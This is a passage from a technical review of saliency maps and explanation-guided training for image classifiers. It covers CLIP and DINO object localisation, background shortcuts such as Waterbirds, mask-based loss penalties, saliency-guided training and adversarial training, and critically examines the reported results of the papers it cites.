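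The results also depend on which attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) are used. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) improves TokenCut on DINO-type models by selecting the heads that respond to objects, including some in middle layers, instead of pooling every head in the last layer. Changing the training objective can also help, though less predictably. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) adds two losses to DINOv2. Adding either loss alone usually made object discovery worse, but adding both improved it on all three test datasets.

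Song, Jang and colleagues (2023) compare architectures more cleanly in *Unsupervised Object Localization with Representer Point Selection*. They assume that long feature vectors tend to lie on objects. They use the lengths to compute one "foreground" direction for a whole dataset, then score each position by how well its features match that direction. On ImageNet, the share of correct boxes was between 64.1% and 67.1% for five self-supervised ResNet-50s, including DINO's, and 73.7% for DINO's transformer. Changing the architecture therefore made more difference there than changing the self-supervised method. On CUB, the bird dataset, DINO's ResNet-50 did better than its transformer, with 96.2% against 91.6%.

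Song and colleagues also report that their method improved on an earlier map of the same MoCo v2 features by 9.7 points on CUB and 7.9 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gain came partly from class information, because that version of the method used a separate direction for each class and a supervised classifier to assign the classes. Without class information, the gain was 5.7 points.

These boxes show that an object's patches have similar features in the backbone. They don't explain a prediction, because a classifier on top of the backbone may still use the snow.

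### Captions in place of classes

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures with captions. With $u_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$ and $s_j$ for that of caption $j$, the image half of the loss is

$$-\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(u_i\cdot s_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i\cdot s_j/\tau)}$$

and the other half matches captions to pictures in the same way. A caption such as "a junco on a snowy branch" gives the encoder a reason to represent the branch and the snow as well as the bird. To classify a picture, one embeds a phrase for each class and picks the phrase with the highest similarity. The text embedding then does the work of the head's weight vector $w_c$.

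The simplest map for CLIP compares the text embedding with each patch's features. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that, for both ResNets and transformers, these maps tend to be higher on the background than on the named object, with scattered bright spots elsewhere. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had reported the same reversal and attributed it to the pooling step. Li and colleagues instead attribute it to the attention layers, which link patches with different content.

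This map does not establish that CLIP relies on backgrounds. The values in a class activation map add up to the logit, but the values in this map do not add up to CLIP's score, because CLIP takes its image embedding from a special class token or an attention-based pooling layer instead of averaging the patches. Attention also moves information between patches, so by the last layer a patch over the snow may carry information about the bird, and a high value there need not mean that the snow itself mattered.

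Li and colleagues corrected the maps without retraining. They added a second path through the later layers, in which each patch gathers information mainly from patches with similar content, and left the feed-forward layers out of this path. Together with a second correction, this raised the average overlap with object outlines by 22 to 36 points, depending on the backbone. CLIP still makes its predictions through the original path, so the new maps describe a computation it does not use, and their better overlap is evidence only of plausibility.

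The second correction is better justified. Li and colleagues found that the bright spots hardly depend on the text and appear even for an empty string. They estimate the part of the features that all the class phrases share and subtract it. This shared part is the text equivalent of a weight vector common to all classes, which has no effect on the softmax output, so removing it brings the map closer to showing what determines the choice between classes.

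CLIP looks better in gradient maps. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which proposes a gradient method for CLIP, finds that ordinary Grad-CAM highlights the named object, though with significant noise. Li and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM favoured the background, so the result may depend on the implementation or the images. In *FVG-PT* (2026), Grad-CAM maps shift away from the foreground on images that CLIP misclassifies, and guiding the encoder back to the foreground improves accuracy. This suggests that using the background contributes to errors, although the maps shown are case studies of failures.

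*From What to How* (2025) tests the faithfulness of importance scores for CLIP's internal components by removing or restoring the components in order of importance. Gradient-based scores did best and random order did worst. The test doesn't cover pixels, but it gives some reason to trust gradients more than raw similarity for showing what CLIP used.

### The backbone or the head

Gairola and colleagues conclude that the training of the classification layer affects saliency maps much more than the backbone's pre-training method. They use the same kinds of probe on every frozen backbone, which removes one confound in the work by Arrighi and colleagues. They also note that B-cos maps of DINO and supervised backbones look very similar when the probes are trained with the same loss.

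Their scores support this conclusion for self-supervised B-cos networks. Switching the probe from cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy raised the grid score by 28 to 37 points, after which the three backbones scored within 10 points of one another. With LRP on the ordinary self-supervised and CLIP backbones, the choice of backbone mattered about as much as the loss. The switch raised scores by 18 to 40 points, and scores with binary cross-entropy ranged from 51% for CLIP to 92% for DINO.

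The more limited claim, that no pre-training method consistently scores highest, is better supported. DINO leads with LRP, but with Integrated Gradients and a linear probe trained with binary cross-entropy, BYOL scores 83% and DINO 70%. On B-cos networks, MoCov2 and DINO score about the same, at 81% and 80%.

The grid score also can't resolve the dispute about backgrounds, because it counts a whole tile as correct. Object discovery results can't show how much the head matters, because the task doesn't use a head.

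A direct test would train backbones with the same architecture, photographs and augmentation, changing only the objective, and then fit identical probes. Arrighi and colleagues kept the architecture and photographs fixed, but not the augmentation or the training of the head. Gairola and colleagues used matching probes, but their backbones differed in more than the objective, and CLIP was trained on different images.

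## Backgrounds, shortcuts and training with human-drawn masks

Zhao and colleagues suggested that class labels lead a network to objects because different classes share backgrounds such as grass and sky. This explanation holds only if the classes do share backgrounds. If snow is more common behind juncos than behind chickadees, it is evidence for "junco", and a network that uses it reaches a lower loss.

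Suppose the bird in a photograph is blurred, and its shape and colour alone make it a junco with probability 0.8 and a chickadee with probability 0.2. A network that uses only the bird can then reach an expected cross-entropy of 0.50 at best. Suppose also that 90% of such juncos but only 20% of such chickadees have snow behind them. The probability of "junco" rises to 0.95 if there is snow and falls to 0.33 if there isn't, so a network that uses both cues can reduce its expected loss to 0.31. An extra cue never raises the lowest achievable loss, and reduces it whenever the cue provides information about the label that the object doesn't.

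In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) see this as a basic shortcoming of labels. A label comes without a reason, so a network can learn any rule that fits the training labels. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the intended task.

### Two tasks with the same labels

In the Waterbirds-100 training set, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. In the test set, each kind of bird is equally likely to be on either. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained a B-cos network on this dataset to tell the two kinds apart. It classified 68.7% of all test images correctly, but only 43.4% of those showing waterbirds on land, which is worse than guessing.

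They also treated the dataset as a different task, telling land from water. The training labels don't favour either task, since "landbird" and "land" apply to exactly the same training photographs. Consistent with this, the unguided network was right about the background in 56.6% of the test images of waterbirds on land, and about the bird in the other 43.4%. Over the whole test set, it was right about the background in 80.1% of the images. Half of the test images have a mismatched background, so its overall scores for background and bird imply that it followed the background in about 61% of the mismatched images and the bird in 39%.

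*Noise or Signal* (2020) uses ordinary photographs to measure the same kind of reliance. It pastes objects onto new backgrounds and compares accuracy when the background comes from a photograph of the same class and when it comes from a random one. It also finds that networks can make accurate predictions from backgrounds alone.

Saliency maps don't always reveal that a network relies on the background. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, studied networks that assign a class to every pixel. One network classified a cow on a road as a horse, and removing the surroundings corrected the mistake. Their saliency method searches for the smallest part of the surroundings that the network needs to keep its prediction for an object. They tested it on artificial images in which one digit always appeared with the same background texture.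 The method located the texture precisely, but gradient-based maps were too noisy to. A gradient map with no clear pattern on the background is therefore weak evidence that the background doesn't affect the prediction.

### Several objects, one label

A one-hot label causes a further problem when a photograph contains several of the listed classes. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a team of seven trained annotators, who could consult the predictions of several models. They found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of the images and no listed class in 3.8%. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, all ImageNet classes. According to Volkov and colleagues, the original label usually reflects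 the search query that found the picture, and often doesn't name the most prominent object.

Estimates of the share of images with more than one object vary widely. Four earlier relabelling projects put it between 11.0% and 21.6%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) gives about 16% for ImageNet and 48% for ImageNetV2, a later test set, and cites an estimate of 30.0% for ImageNet from a random sample of 1,000 images. The estimates depend heavily on how small an object can be and still count. Volkov and colleagues say their figure is high because they at first labelled everything they could find. They make no claims about the training images, which are the ones a network learns from.

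Suppose a network gives the mouse photograph probabilities of 0.5 for "mouse" and 0.4 for "keyboard". The one-hot targets are 1 and 0, so the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two logits are −0.5 and 0.4. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $0.5\,\eta h$ to the mouse weights and subtracts $0.4\,\eta h$ from the keyboard weights, where $h$ is the vector of pooled features. Because $h$ includes features of both objects, the keyboard's features become evidence for "mouse" and against "keyboard".

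Photographs with the label "keyboard" have the opposite effect. If mice and keyboards always appeared together, and half of the photographs had each label, the loss would be lowest when the two classes had equal probabilities. The labels would then not tie the mouse map to the mouse. Only photographs that show one object without the other can do that. Binary cross-entropy doesn't solve the problem if the labels stay one-hot, because the target for the keyboard is still 0 in photographs labeled "mouse".

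Volkov and colleagues also classified 96,051 tight crops around single objects. EVA-02, the most accurate network on full images, scored 33.5 points lower on the crops, and they attribute such losses to missing context. But the crops cover only a third of the image on average, and many of the objects are tiny. The scoring is also stricter for crops, because a prediction for a full image counts as correct if it matches any of its valid labels. When they expanded each crop as far as possible without touching another annotated object, the loss shrank to 13.6 points. Some of that may be due to context, but the test can't show how much.

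### Reading a concept into a map

People who know what a network is supposed to detect may see that concept in its maps whether or not the network has learned it. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinician who uses a network to diagnose metabolic disorders from images. The map highlights a build-up of fat in the liver. The clinician knows that fatty liver is a metabolic condition and assumes that the network recognises it too, but the map shows only which pixels mattered, not what the network detected there. The paper does not test this bias on people, but it cites two studies that found it in users of AI explanations.

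Their remedy is to state the expected map as a numerical hypothesis, such as "if the prediction is correct, at least 10% of the attribution is on the target object", and then check it on a whole dataset. They call agreement between the maps and the concept a person has in mind "semantic match".

In one experiment, Cinà and colleagues trained a network on artificial images of four to nine coloured rectangles, exactly one of them red. The task was to decide whether the red shape was big or small compared with the others. The network was right on 91.5% of the test images, which suggests that it compared the red shape with the others. They then computed maps with SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution from the network's outputs with different parts of the input present. But the red shape typically received no more than about a tenth of the attribution. Even together with the largest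 and smallest shapes, which also determine the correct answer, it usually received less than half.

Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations. This may be right, but they don't compare the red shape's share of the attribution with its share of the area. A shape that fills 3% of the picture and receives 6% of the attribution, for example, has twice the share that an even map would give it. It is also hard to see how a network could do so well on new images without using the size of the red shape, unless the images contain another cue to the answer. The SHAP maps may understate the shape's role, and Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the maps being faithful. In either case, the accuracy suggests that the network uses the shape's size, but the maps don't support this.

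They found a better match on VOC2006, a set of real photographs, where a network detected vehicles with 87.6% accuracy. They conclude that the network relies on the objects and not at all on context. However, the median distance between the maps and a reference map with at least 90% of its attribution in the object's box was about 0.45. The typical map therefore had only around half of its attribution in the box, so context could have played a large role.

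### Adding a mask to the loss

If labels can't separate an object from its surroundings, people can mark the object and training can use the marks. This approach is called explanation-guided learning. In its usual form, it adds a penalty on the saliency map to the task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{expl}}(A, M)$$

$A$ is the map, $M$ is a mask with 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The map has to be differentiable because training changes the model's weights to improve it.

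Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised input gradients in regions that people had marked as irrelevant. For one image, their penalty is

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_d \Big((1-M_d)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k\Big)^2$$

where $d$ runs over the input values and $k$ over the classes. They did not also require large gradients on the object, because even a relevant pixel can have a small gradient when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

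They first tried this on tiny artificial images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corner pixels had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Networks trained on the labels alone learned the corner rule every time. Penalising the corners made them learn the other rule. This required masks for about 1,000 images, or 50 if every training batch included some masked images.

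Their second image test, Decoy MNIST, added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A network trained on labels alone reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but 55% on the test set, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Penalising gradients on the squares restored test accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

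Tao and Shokri found the same penalty much less useful on small datasets without a planted decoy. They trained networks to distinguish drawings of triangular-headed foxes from drawings of round-headed cats, with a mask over part of each head's outline, then tested them on plain triangles and circles. With 100 training images, 30 networks averaged 62.3% accuracy with labels alone and 60.6% with the gradient penalty. Tao and Shokri suggest that the gradients of the two loss terms can pull the weights in opposite directions.

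Their own method alternates between ordinary training on the labels and training an extra layer to make the features of the full image match those of the masked image. It reached 81.3% on the same test and beat both alternatives in most of their comparisons. However, with 1,000 images and one class nine times as common as the other, training on labels alone did slightly better (83.4% against 82.5%). The method uses the mask to change the network's input and never computes a saliency map during training.

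### Boxes and contrasting classes

Outlining objects by hand is expensive, so Rao and colleagues used bounding boxes. They turned the energy pointing game, the share of positive attribution inside the box, into a loss:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{x,y} M(x,y)\,A^+(x,y)}{\sum_{x,y} A^+(x,y)}$$

Here $A^+$ is the map with negative values set to zero. The loss does not specify how to distribute the attribution within the box. Another penalty, the L1 loss, measures the difference between the map and the box pixel by pixel, so it encourages the map to fill the whole box, including any background in the corners. A third penalty rewards high values inside the box and is unaffected by values outside it. A fourth generalises Ross and colleagues' penalty to other kinds of map.

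Rao and colleagues compared the four losses on two collections of multi-label photographs. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the energy pointing score, and the L1 loss gave the best trade-off between classification and overlap with the boxes. This is unsurprising, because each loss optimises something very close to the measure it did best on. In a less circular test, which compared the maps with object outlines not used in training, the energy loss put more of the attribution within the boxes on the object itself than the L1 loss did.

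The energy loss needs few annotations. Training with boxes for 25 photographs, 1% of one training set, raised the energy pointing score of a B-cos network by up to 23 points and lowered its classification score by 0.3 points. Enlarging the boxes by up to 50% made almost no difference. Classification usually got a little worse as the maps improved, probably because the test photographs had the same typical surroundings as the training ones, so a network that relied less on context lost useful evidence.

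Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, also use the map for the wrong class. In a task with two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between their logits, so they compare the difference between the two classes' maps with the human map. If $t$ and $f$ are the class activation maps for the true and false class and $H$ is the human map, the penalty is the mean squared error between $H$ and $t - f$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Unlike a penalty on $t$ alone, this one doesn't depend on any weight vector that the two classes share. A second version compares $t$ with $H$ and $f$ with $1-H$, and a third compares $t$ with $H$ and $f$ with $1-t$.

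They trained ten networks for each version and measured AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one.

| Task | True-class map only | Difference of maps | Both maps against $H$ | False-class map against $1-t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.855 |
| Fake irises, new attack types | 0.786 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
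| Synthetic faces, new generators | 0.602 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.609 |

The improvement from 0.602 to 0.651 on synthetic faces is probably real, since the standard deviations between runs were 0.02 to 0.04. The gain of 0.004 on irises is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.09, so the evidence for Piland and colleagues' conclusion that the last version improves generalisation is weak. Every network in the table is guided, including the one in the first column, so the table can't show whether guidance itself helped.

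### Seven penalties on chest X-rays

*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) compared seven versions of a penalty, each at four weights, on seven chest X-ray tasks. Each task was to detect one disease, and radiologists had drawn boxes around the abnormalities. The penalty was the share of the top half of the Grad-CAM map that fell outside the boxes. The versions differed in the score used to compute the Grad-CAM map. One used the disease logit alone, and the other six used the difference between the two classes' logits or probabilities, either unchanged, as an absolute value or squared.

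Adding the penalty or changing its weight hardly affected median accuracy, though heavier weights made results more variable and lowered the mean slightly. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the whole map fell inside the boxes, but the maps touched fewer of the boxes. The measures that Faruqui and Dubey call "spatial faithfulness" assess plausibility, because they compare the maps with radiologists' boxes. Faruqui and Dubey did not test whether the networks relied on different evidence.

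They recommend the squared logit difference, but once maps are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it always gives the same map as the absolute difference. It also gives the same map as the plain difference, except when the network wrongly favours "healthy". To see why, let $d = z_1 - z_0$ be the disease logit minus the healthy one. Six of the seven scores are functions of $d$ alone, including the difference in probabilities, which equals $\tanh(d/2)$. If the score is $\varphi(d)$, the Grad-CAM weights are $\varphi'(d)$ times those for $d$ itself. This factor is the same across the whole image, so rescaling removes it unless it is negative. They trained only one network for each combination, so the differences they report among these six scores probably come from chance or from rounding errors when the gradients are very small.

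The poor result for the disease logit alone is easier to explain. That logit is the only one of the seven scores that changes when both logits shift together, so its map includes any weights the two classes share.

The share of the map's top half that lies in the boxes fell when the penalty's weight rose, which is also hard to reconcile with the formulas, because the penalty is exactly one minus that share. As written, the penalty turns the map into zeros and ones before comparing it with the boxes, and that step gives training no useful gradient. The code may do something different, since the explanation loss did fall during training.

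### Planted shortcuts

A dataset with known shortcuts lets researchers check whether guidance changes what a network relies on. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built one by pasting clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto photographs from CIFAR-10. The task was to sort the clothes into ten classes. They planted three kinds of shortcut, each in its own version of the dataset: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background photograph linked to the class, and a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. A clean version had no shortcut.

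They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that came pretrained on ImageNet. Each guided network used one of four added losses or a combination of all four. Two of the losses use the mask to alter the input, and two use it to constrain the gradient map for the correct class:

| Added loss | What it does | Accuracy when the shortcut is random | Attribution on the object |
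|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Trains on the object alone, on a plain background | Clearest gains, for squares and strong background shortcuts | Modest gains |
| Uncertainty | Asks for equal class probabilities when the object is covered | Rarely improves | No consistent gain |
| Invariance | Penalises attribution outside the object | Smaller, less consistent gains | Large gains |
| Alignment | Matches the map to the object's mask | Smaller, less consistent gains | Large gains |

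Without guidance, the networks learned the shortcuts. As the shortcuts became more reliable, accuracy rose on test images with the same shortcut and fell on images where the shortcut was random.

On the images with random shortcuts, altering the input raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while constraining the map raised it by at most 1.6. Constraining the map did more to increase attribution on the object, with average gains of up to 14 points. Gains were small on the clean dataset and with weak shortcuts. The combined loss helped with some of the squares but often lowered accuracy on images where the shortcut still worked.

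Sufficiency can remove only what lies outside the mask. Keeping only the object removes a square in the corner or a misleading background, but a colour tint remains because it covers the object too. Sufficiency's gains were therefore weaker for the tint, and the two map losses became more competitive.

Even the small accuracy gains may be slightly overstated. For each added loss, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the best of five weights by accuracy on the random-shortcut test images, then reported the gain on those same images. Someone who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have such images to choose the weight with.

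To measure reliance more directly, they tested each network on the object without the shortcut and on the shortcut without the object. The difference between the two accuracies shows which one the network relies on more. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the object most consistently, again mainly for squares and strong background shortcuts. Part of the shift could arise because Sufficiency trains on images of the object on a plain background, the same kind of image used in the test. The accuracy gains with random shortcuts are better evidence, because those test images have full backgrounds.

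How much the maps improved also depended on the method used to compute them. Both map losses used input gradients during training, and the three gradient-based methods (gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients) put more of their attribution on the object afterwards. LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records the change in the output, improved less, and not as consistently. If the networks had switched to relying on the object, one would expect all six methods to show it.

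### Plausible maps without greater faithfulness

Dembinsky and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing pixels with a neutral value in steps, once from most to least salient and once in the reverse order. Let $M_i$ and $L_i$ be the shares of images that keep their original prediction after step $i$ in the first and second order. The score is

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_i - M_i)\Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3$$

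so it is high when removing the top pixels changes the prediction quickly and removing the bottom ones does not. The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight.

Neither kind of guidance raised this score reliably. The map losses sometimes raised it for the ResNet's gradient maps, while Sufficiency often lowered it for the ResNet. Guidance raised it more often for the transformer, but the losses had no consistent ranking. When background shortcuts matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and shifted reliance towards the object, yet the score fell for all six saliency methods.

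With the combined loss, the conflict was even clearer when the corner square matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy with random squares rose, the network depended more on the object and less on the square, and the maps moved onto the object. By these measures the guidance had worked, but the faithfulness score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps moved further towards the object than the network's behaviour did. The unguided network's maps could score well because they marked the square that the network relied on.

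The fall could also come from how the networks use the image rather than from worse maps. A network that depends on one small square loses its prediction as soon as the square is removed, so a good map scores very high. If a network instead gathers evidence from a whole shirt, it may keep its prediction after losing any small part of it, and even a perfect map would score lower. Comparing each score with the one for pixels removed in random order would not settle this, because random order gives an expected score near zero for both networks. A better check would be to search for the pixel order that scores highest on each network and see how close the maps' scores come to that maximum.

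### How a network can satisfy the penalty

The junco example from the discussion of shift invariance shows that a map can improve without any change in predictions. Subtracting 3 from every class's snow weight in the example's second head moves the junco map entirely onto the bird. A penalty on the junco logit's map would then drop to zero, even though the network still uses the snow exactly as before.

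Cross-entropy stays the same when all the logits shift by the same amount, so even a small penalty could cause such a shift. Dembinsky and colleagues computed their gradient maps from logits, so their networks could have improved in this way. They did not test for this, which could be done by computing the maps from log-odds, since a shared shift does not alter them. Ross and colleagues' penalty doesn't have this weakness because it uses log probabilities.

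A network can also satisfy a gradient penalty by flattening its response, so that the slope is zero at an input the output depends on, as in the one-variable example behind Integrated Gradients. For example, a prediction can depend entirely on the colour of a corner square even though small changes to the square have no effect and the gradient there is zero. This can happen whether the penalty is on the gradients of log probabilities or of logits.

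In maps from late layers, such as Grad-CAM, a highlighted position may not show where in the image the information came from. Each position in the feature grid combines information from a wide area of the image, so a feature over the bird may partly encode the snow around it. A penalty could then move the map onto the bird by moving information about the snow to the bird's position.

Piland and colleagues showed that the same kind of loss that draws a map onto a bird can also draw it onto the border of the image, which has nothing to do with the task. As they did with ImageNet networks, they directed the maps to the border, here by replacing the human map with a map of the border. In most of their examples, the map for the correct class moved to the border, and they report that the networks' performance did not suffer. A network for detecting fake irises was more resistant.

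### Evidence that guidance changes behaviour

Despite these possibilities, map penalties can work. In Ross and colleagues' test with grey squares, accuracy rose from 55% to about 96% on images where the squares were random. Changing the maps alone could not have raised accuracy, so the network must have stopped relying on the squares.

The Waterbirds experiment is the best evidence from more realistic images, because Rao and colleagues used the same photographs and labels to guide networks toward either the bird or the background. They rewarded attribution inside the bird's bounding box for the bird task and outside it for the background task. They used boxes for only 1% of the training images and averaged the results over four runs.

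| Training | Birds: waterbirds on land | Birds: all images | Background: waterbirds on land | Background: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| Energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

With the energy loss, the networks became better at whichever task the boxes indicated. A general benefit such as stronger regularisation could not easily explain this, because the two tasks have opposite correct answers for waterbirds on land. The effect is modest, though, since the bird network still classified only 56.1% of waterbirds on land correctly after guidance, compared with 50% for random guessing.

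Several differences might explain why the map penalty worked much better for Ross and colleagues than for Dembinsky and colleagues. Ross and colleagues penalised the size of the gradient on the shortcut, so the network had to become less sensitive to it, at least locally. Invariance and Alignment first rescale the map, so a network can also satisfy them by becoming more sensitive to the object while its response to the shortcut stays the same. Ross and colleagues also used a much simpler network and marked the exact location of the shortcut. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

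When the shortcut lies outside the object, training on masked images is the more direct remedy. Rao and colleagues compared only the two map penalties on Waterbirds, so their results don't show whether training on the same few birds cut out of their backgrounds would have worked better.

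## Making saliency maps sparser and more stable without annotations

Penalising a map against a mask and training on cut-out objects both require someone to mark the object. Other training methods use only class labels and restrict how the output responds to changes in the picture. They may, for example, require the prediction to stay the same when random colours replace the pixels that matter least. Such restrictions often make gradient maps less noisy, but they don't specify where the object is, so a cleaner map could still highlight the snow behind the junco.

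### Saliency-guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the idea that an irrelevant pixel should have a gradient near zero. For each training image $X$, their procedure takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel.
2. Rank the pixels by gradient and replace the lowest half with random colours, which gives a masked image $\tilde X$.
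3. Run both images through the network.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big)$$

The second term measures how far the class probabilities for the two images differ. A gradient describes only very small changes to a pixel, while the masking makes large ones. The loss therefore pushes the network to be insensitive to large changes wherever it is already insensitive to small ones. (The formula in the paper sorts gradients with their signs, which would mask the most negative ones first. Ranking by absolute size is presumably what it means, since the text counts strongly negative gradients as informative.)

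Accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST, from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 96.9% on photographs of 260 bird species. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 155 minutes instead of 47. Gradient values clustered more tightly around zero, with a few large exceptions, so the maps were sparser.

On MNIST, Ismail and colleagues also measured accuracy as they turned the most salient pixels black. The area under the accuracy curve fell from 3,360 to 1,818 for gradient maps, where lower is better. They ran this test only on MNIST because black naturally represents empty space in those images. As in other deletion tests, the steeper drop in accuracy could also mean that the network depends on fewer pixels.

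The best evidence that the maps find the right features comes from ten artificial time-series datasets in which the informative entries are known. For a convolutional network, the margin by which the precision score of gradient maps exceeded that of a random ranking rose from 0.106 to 0.168. For a transformer, the score stayed slightly below that of a random ranking. For photographs, the claim that the maps highlight the object and not the background rests on example images.

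### Reinforcing the cue already in use

The masking step depends on the network's gradients, so it could strengthen a shortcut. Suppose the difference between a network's logits for "junco" and "chickadee" is a weighted sum of a bird feature and a snow feature, both equal to 1 in a junco photograph. With weights of 1 for the bird and 3 for the snow, the difference is 4 and the probability of "junco" is 0.982. Snow has the larger gradient, so the procedure masks the bird. If masking sets the bird feature to zero, the probability drops to 0.953 and the KL term is 0.012.

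Weights of 0 for the bird and 4 for snow give the same prediction for the full photograph, but reduce the KL term to zero. Equal weights of 2 raise it to 0.073. Training therefore moves the network further towards snow. If the bird had started with the larger weight, training would have moved the network towards the bird. As long as both cues fit the labels, the loss strengthens whichever cue already has the larger weight.

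Ismail and colleagues did not test planted shortcuts, but a later comparison gives some indirect evidence. In *From Attribution to Action* (AAAI 2026), Hong, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on one of the four photo collections in VLCS, which share the same five classes, and tested them on the other three. Saliency-guided training beat ordinary training in 7 of the 12 pairings, but its average accuracy was lower, at 63.4% compared with 64.6%. Networks trained on Caltech101 with saliency guidance scored 5 to 10 points lower on every other collection than those trained there without it. Greater dependence on cues specific to Caltech101 would produce this drop, though the accuracies don't show which cues the networks used.

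### Adversarial training as a penalty on gradients

Adversarial training makes a network resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\epsilon$ for the largest change allowed in any pixel, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, usually by taking repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient. The outer minimisation then trains the network on the altered image.

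When $\epsilon$ is small, the loss is nearly linear around the image. The worst change moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that hurts, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

Adversarial training thus acts like a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which favours sparse gradients. The gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same Euclidean length, but with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the attack raises the loss by 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

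Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a more careful version of this claim for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They study an objective closely related to adversarial training, and identical to it for one choice of loss. As the dataset and the network grow and $\epsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate, the solutions approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among such classifiers, it minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of complexity.

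In that limit, adversarial training keeps a cue that improves the prediction, even if that cue is the snow. When two cues are equally informative, the penalty should favour the one with higher contrast. To change a linear score by 1, a pixel that differs by 0.8 between two classes needs a weight of 1.25, while a pixel that differs by 0.2 needs a weight of 5. Bright snow may therefore incur a smaller penalty than a faint marking on a wing.

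Adversarial training also leaves the shift invariance of the loss in place, so logit maps remain ambiguous in principle.

### Tests where the true features are known

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. Their retraining test was much like the one Han and colleagues used for distilled networks. They retrained one network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking scores zero on average.

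Ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet scored below zero whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels remained, meaning that pixels with small gradients were more useful to the new network than pixels with large ones. Adversarially trained ResNets scored above zero, and larger attack budgets during training raised the score further. However, a simple ordinary network trained on photographs of house numbers also scored above zero.

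Because retraining can't show which pixels the original network used, Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, in which each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they evidently relied on the digit.

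The gradient maps of the ordinary networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' maps also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the problem feature leakage, in which the map for one image also marks places where other images have their evidence.

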